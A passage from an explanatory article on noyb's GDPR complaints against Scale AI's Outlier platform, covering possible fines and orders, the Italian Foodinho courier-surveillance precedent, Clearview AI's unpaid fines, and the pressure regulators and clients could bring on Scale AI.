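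If the regulator finds a breach, the mildest measure it can take is a reprimand. It can also order Scale AI to answer the access requests, which would take the company little time. It can order the company to remove the pixels from task pages or ask for valid consent to use them, to erase face scans, or to stop a particular use of data.

Scale AI could avoid some of these orders by changing its site before regulators issue them. Ten of noyb's 101 complaints ended with what the group calls an "other outcome", mostly because the website had stopped using the tool. Regulators closed those cases without deciding whether the earlier use had been legal. If Scale AI removed the TikTok pixel, current workers would benefit, but noyb might not get the ruling it wants to use against other platforms.

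### How large a fine could be

For most of the breaches that noyb alleges, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore raises the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion, for example, could be fined up to €40 million. The maximum fine for failing to carry out a risk assessment is half as much.

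Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. That was roughly €800 million, which would put the maximum fine at about €32 million. The company then expected revenue of $2 billion for 2025, which would raise the maximum to about €70 million. But that forecast predates Meta's investment, after which Google and other clients reportedly planned to take work elsewhere. The maximum is based on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so the limit on a fine issued in 2028 would depend on revenue in 2027.

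The maximum fine would be much higher if Scale AI and Meta counted as one business. EU law includes a parent company's turnover in the calculation when the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary. Meta had revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024, and 4% of that is over $6 billion. But Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI reportedly carries no votes, so a regulator would need strong evidence that Meta directs the company.

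Real fines for monitoring workers have usually been far below these maximums. The French ones discussed earlier were €40,000 for the estate agency and, after the appeal, €15 million for Amazon's warehouses. In the nearest recent example involving trackers, the French regulator CNIL fined two companies in a retail group a total of €7 million because their mobile app used a tracker without consent, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, which dates the fine to 29 October 2026, two days after noyb filed its complaints about Outlier. That case also began with a complaint from noyb, and the fine came more than two and a half years after the CNIL inspected the app in March 2024.

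### The food couriers of Foodinho

The case most like Outlier's led to a €5 million fine on Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in 2024. It began after a courier was fatally injured in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Foodinho disabled his account, and its system automatically sent him a message saying so. After press reports about this, Italy's data protection regulator sent inspectors to Foodinho's office that December, according to the regulator's decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024).

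The inspectors returned twice in 2023, the second time after receiving a report about the couriers' app. They examined the outside companies' code in the app, much as noyb's partners later examined Outlier's. Braze, a marketing service, received couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers. Two other services received the identification numbers, and one also received details about the phone. Google Maps, built into the app, collected couriers' locations even outside their shifts. Foodinho said it received this information but did not use it.

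Reversing.Works, one of noyb's partners in the Outlier case, had been investigating the same app. One of its investigators posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified Android phone and found that it tracked couriers in the background outside working hours. An analysis of the app's network traffic then showed that it sent data on their movements to undisclosed companies. This is the campaigners' own account, from EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, but the regulator's inspections covered both the tracking and the data sharing.

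Foodinho's face checks also resembled Outlier's. Couriers sent an identity document and a selfie to the company Jumio, then had to take further selfies at random times, once a day during a test in early 2023. Those who didn't comply could lose their accounts. Foodinho had earlier suspended the checks because a fault closed the app and recorded a failed attempt, which could block couriers who had done nothing wrong.

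Foodinho defended the checks much as Scale AI might. It said they deterred illegal labour brokers, who exploit couriers working under other people's names, and that it had adopted the checks after discussing the problem with public authorities. It relied on the GDPR's exception for duties under employment law rather than on consent, but the regulator rejected this.

It also objected to the way software managed the couriers. In Florence, a courier's "excellence score", which affected the booking of shifts, was based 45% on the number of deliveries, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work at busy times and 5% on turning up for booked shifts. Foodinho said its staff intervened enough that the process was not fully automated. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists articles on safeguards for automated decisions, biometric data, information, security, risk assessments and keeping data too long.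 Foodinho had set a limit of ten years for keeping data, even locations.

Foodinho's €5 million fine comes to about €140 for each of the 35,000 couriers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho* reports that the regulator also ordered the company to stop using couriers' biometric data and to stop sharing their locations. The company also had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings and follow Italian labour law on remote monitoring, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

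It is unclear whether Foodinho appealed. In December 2023 it was still fighting its earlier €2.6 million fine in court, and it asked the regulator to suspend the second case until the court case ended.

Privacy law can also lead a company to delete records that workers need as evidence. Four couriers are suing Foodinho in Milan for recognition as employees and for unpaid wages. In January 2026 the company's general manager told the court that it had deleted all its data on couriers' shifts on its privacy officer's instructions, LaPresse (2026) reported. Foodinho therefore could not produce the records the judge had asked for. Outlier workers who want to claim pay for unpaid hours have reason to ask for their data before anyone orders Scale AI to delete it.

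The Italian decision is a good precedent for noyb on face checks and outside code, but enforcement was much simpler because Foodinho is an Italian company with an office where inspectors could sit beside an employee and look through the system. The facts also differ, since couriers' locations are more sensitive and Outlier's workers may have agreed to the face scans on Persona's pages, a defence Foodinho didn't use.

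### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview shows what can happen when a company has nothing in Europe to lose.

| Country | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Italy | €20 million fine in 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million fine in 2022 |
| France | €20 million fine in 2022, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the order that came with it |
| Austria | Breach found in 2023 and an order to erase the complainant's data, but no fine |
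| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine in 2024 |

Clearview AI's fines add up to almost €96 million and are still mostly unpaid, according to Particle.news' *Noyb Files Criminal Complaint in Austria Targeting Clearview AI*. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' penalties, so a European regulator generally needs to find company assets in Europe to collect a fine. Clearview has said it has no office or customers in the EU.

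noyb has therefore asked Austrian prosecutors to consider criminal charges, which could make Clearview's executives personally liable. An executive can't ignore a criminal case as easily as a company can ignore a fine, especially if they want to travel to Europe. The prosecutors would first have to open a case, and it would be an early test of this approach.

### Why Scale AI may be easier to press

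Unlike Clearview, Scale AI needs workers in Europe. A client that wants its chatbot to write good Italian needs people who write it well, and many of them live in Italy. If the Italian regulator banned Outlier from using the personal data of workers there, Scale AI would have to defy the order openly or stop giving them tasks.

Such a ban would put the complainants and their colleagues out of work, so a regulator that wants to protect workers would probably choose a narrower order, such as removing the pixels. Scale AI would also have less reason to resist a narrow order, because without a TikTok pixel on its task pages it would lose some information about its advertisements. Clearview, by contrast, argues that having to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

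Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, but its stake in Scale AI gives regulators limited power over Scale AI because a shareholder does not normally have to pay a company's fines. Meta does answer to the Irish regulator for Facebook's use of data from Outlier. LinkedIn and TikTok also have their European headquarters in Dublin. If Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok all refused data from Outlier's task pages, that would resolve much of the complaint about advertising networks for current workers, without Scale AI's cooperation.

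Clients could have more influence. A bank or government department in Europe that buys data from Scale AI can require changes in its next contract, and AI-WORLd's plan to hold clients liable gives such clients a reason to do so. A country trying to collect a fine might also be able to seize money that a European client owes Scale AI, depending on national law and on which company signed the contract. If OpenAI in San Francisco pays Scale AI in San Francisco, that payment can't be seized in Europe.

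### Where the complaints stand

The complaints are at the earliest stage. None of the four regulators appears to have made a decision public by 6 December, and no reports appear to have emerged that Outlier has changed or that a client has acted on the allegations. Regulators rarely announce that they have started reading a complaint, so they may already have written to Scale AI.

Under the GDPR, people can go to court if a regulator has not told them about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. In this case, that deadline is 27 January 2027, and a letter saying that the investigation continues would meet it.
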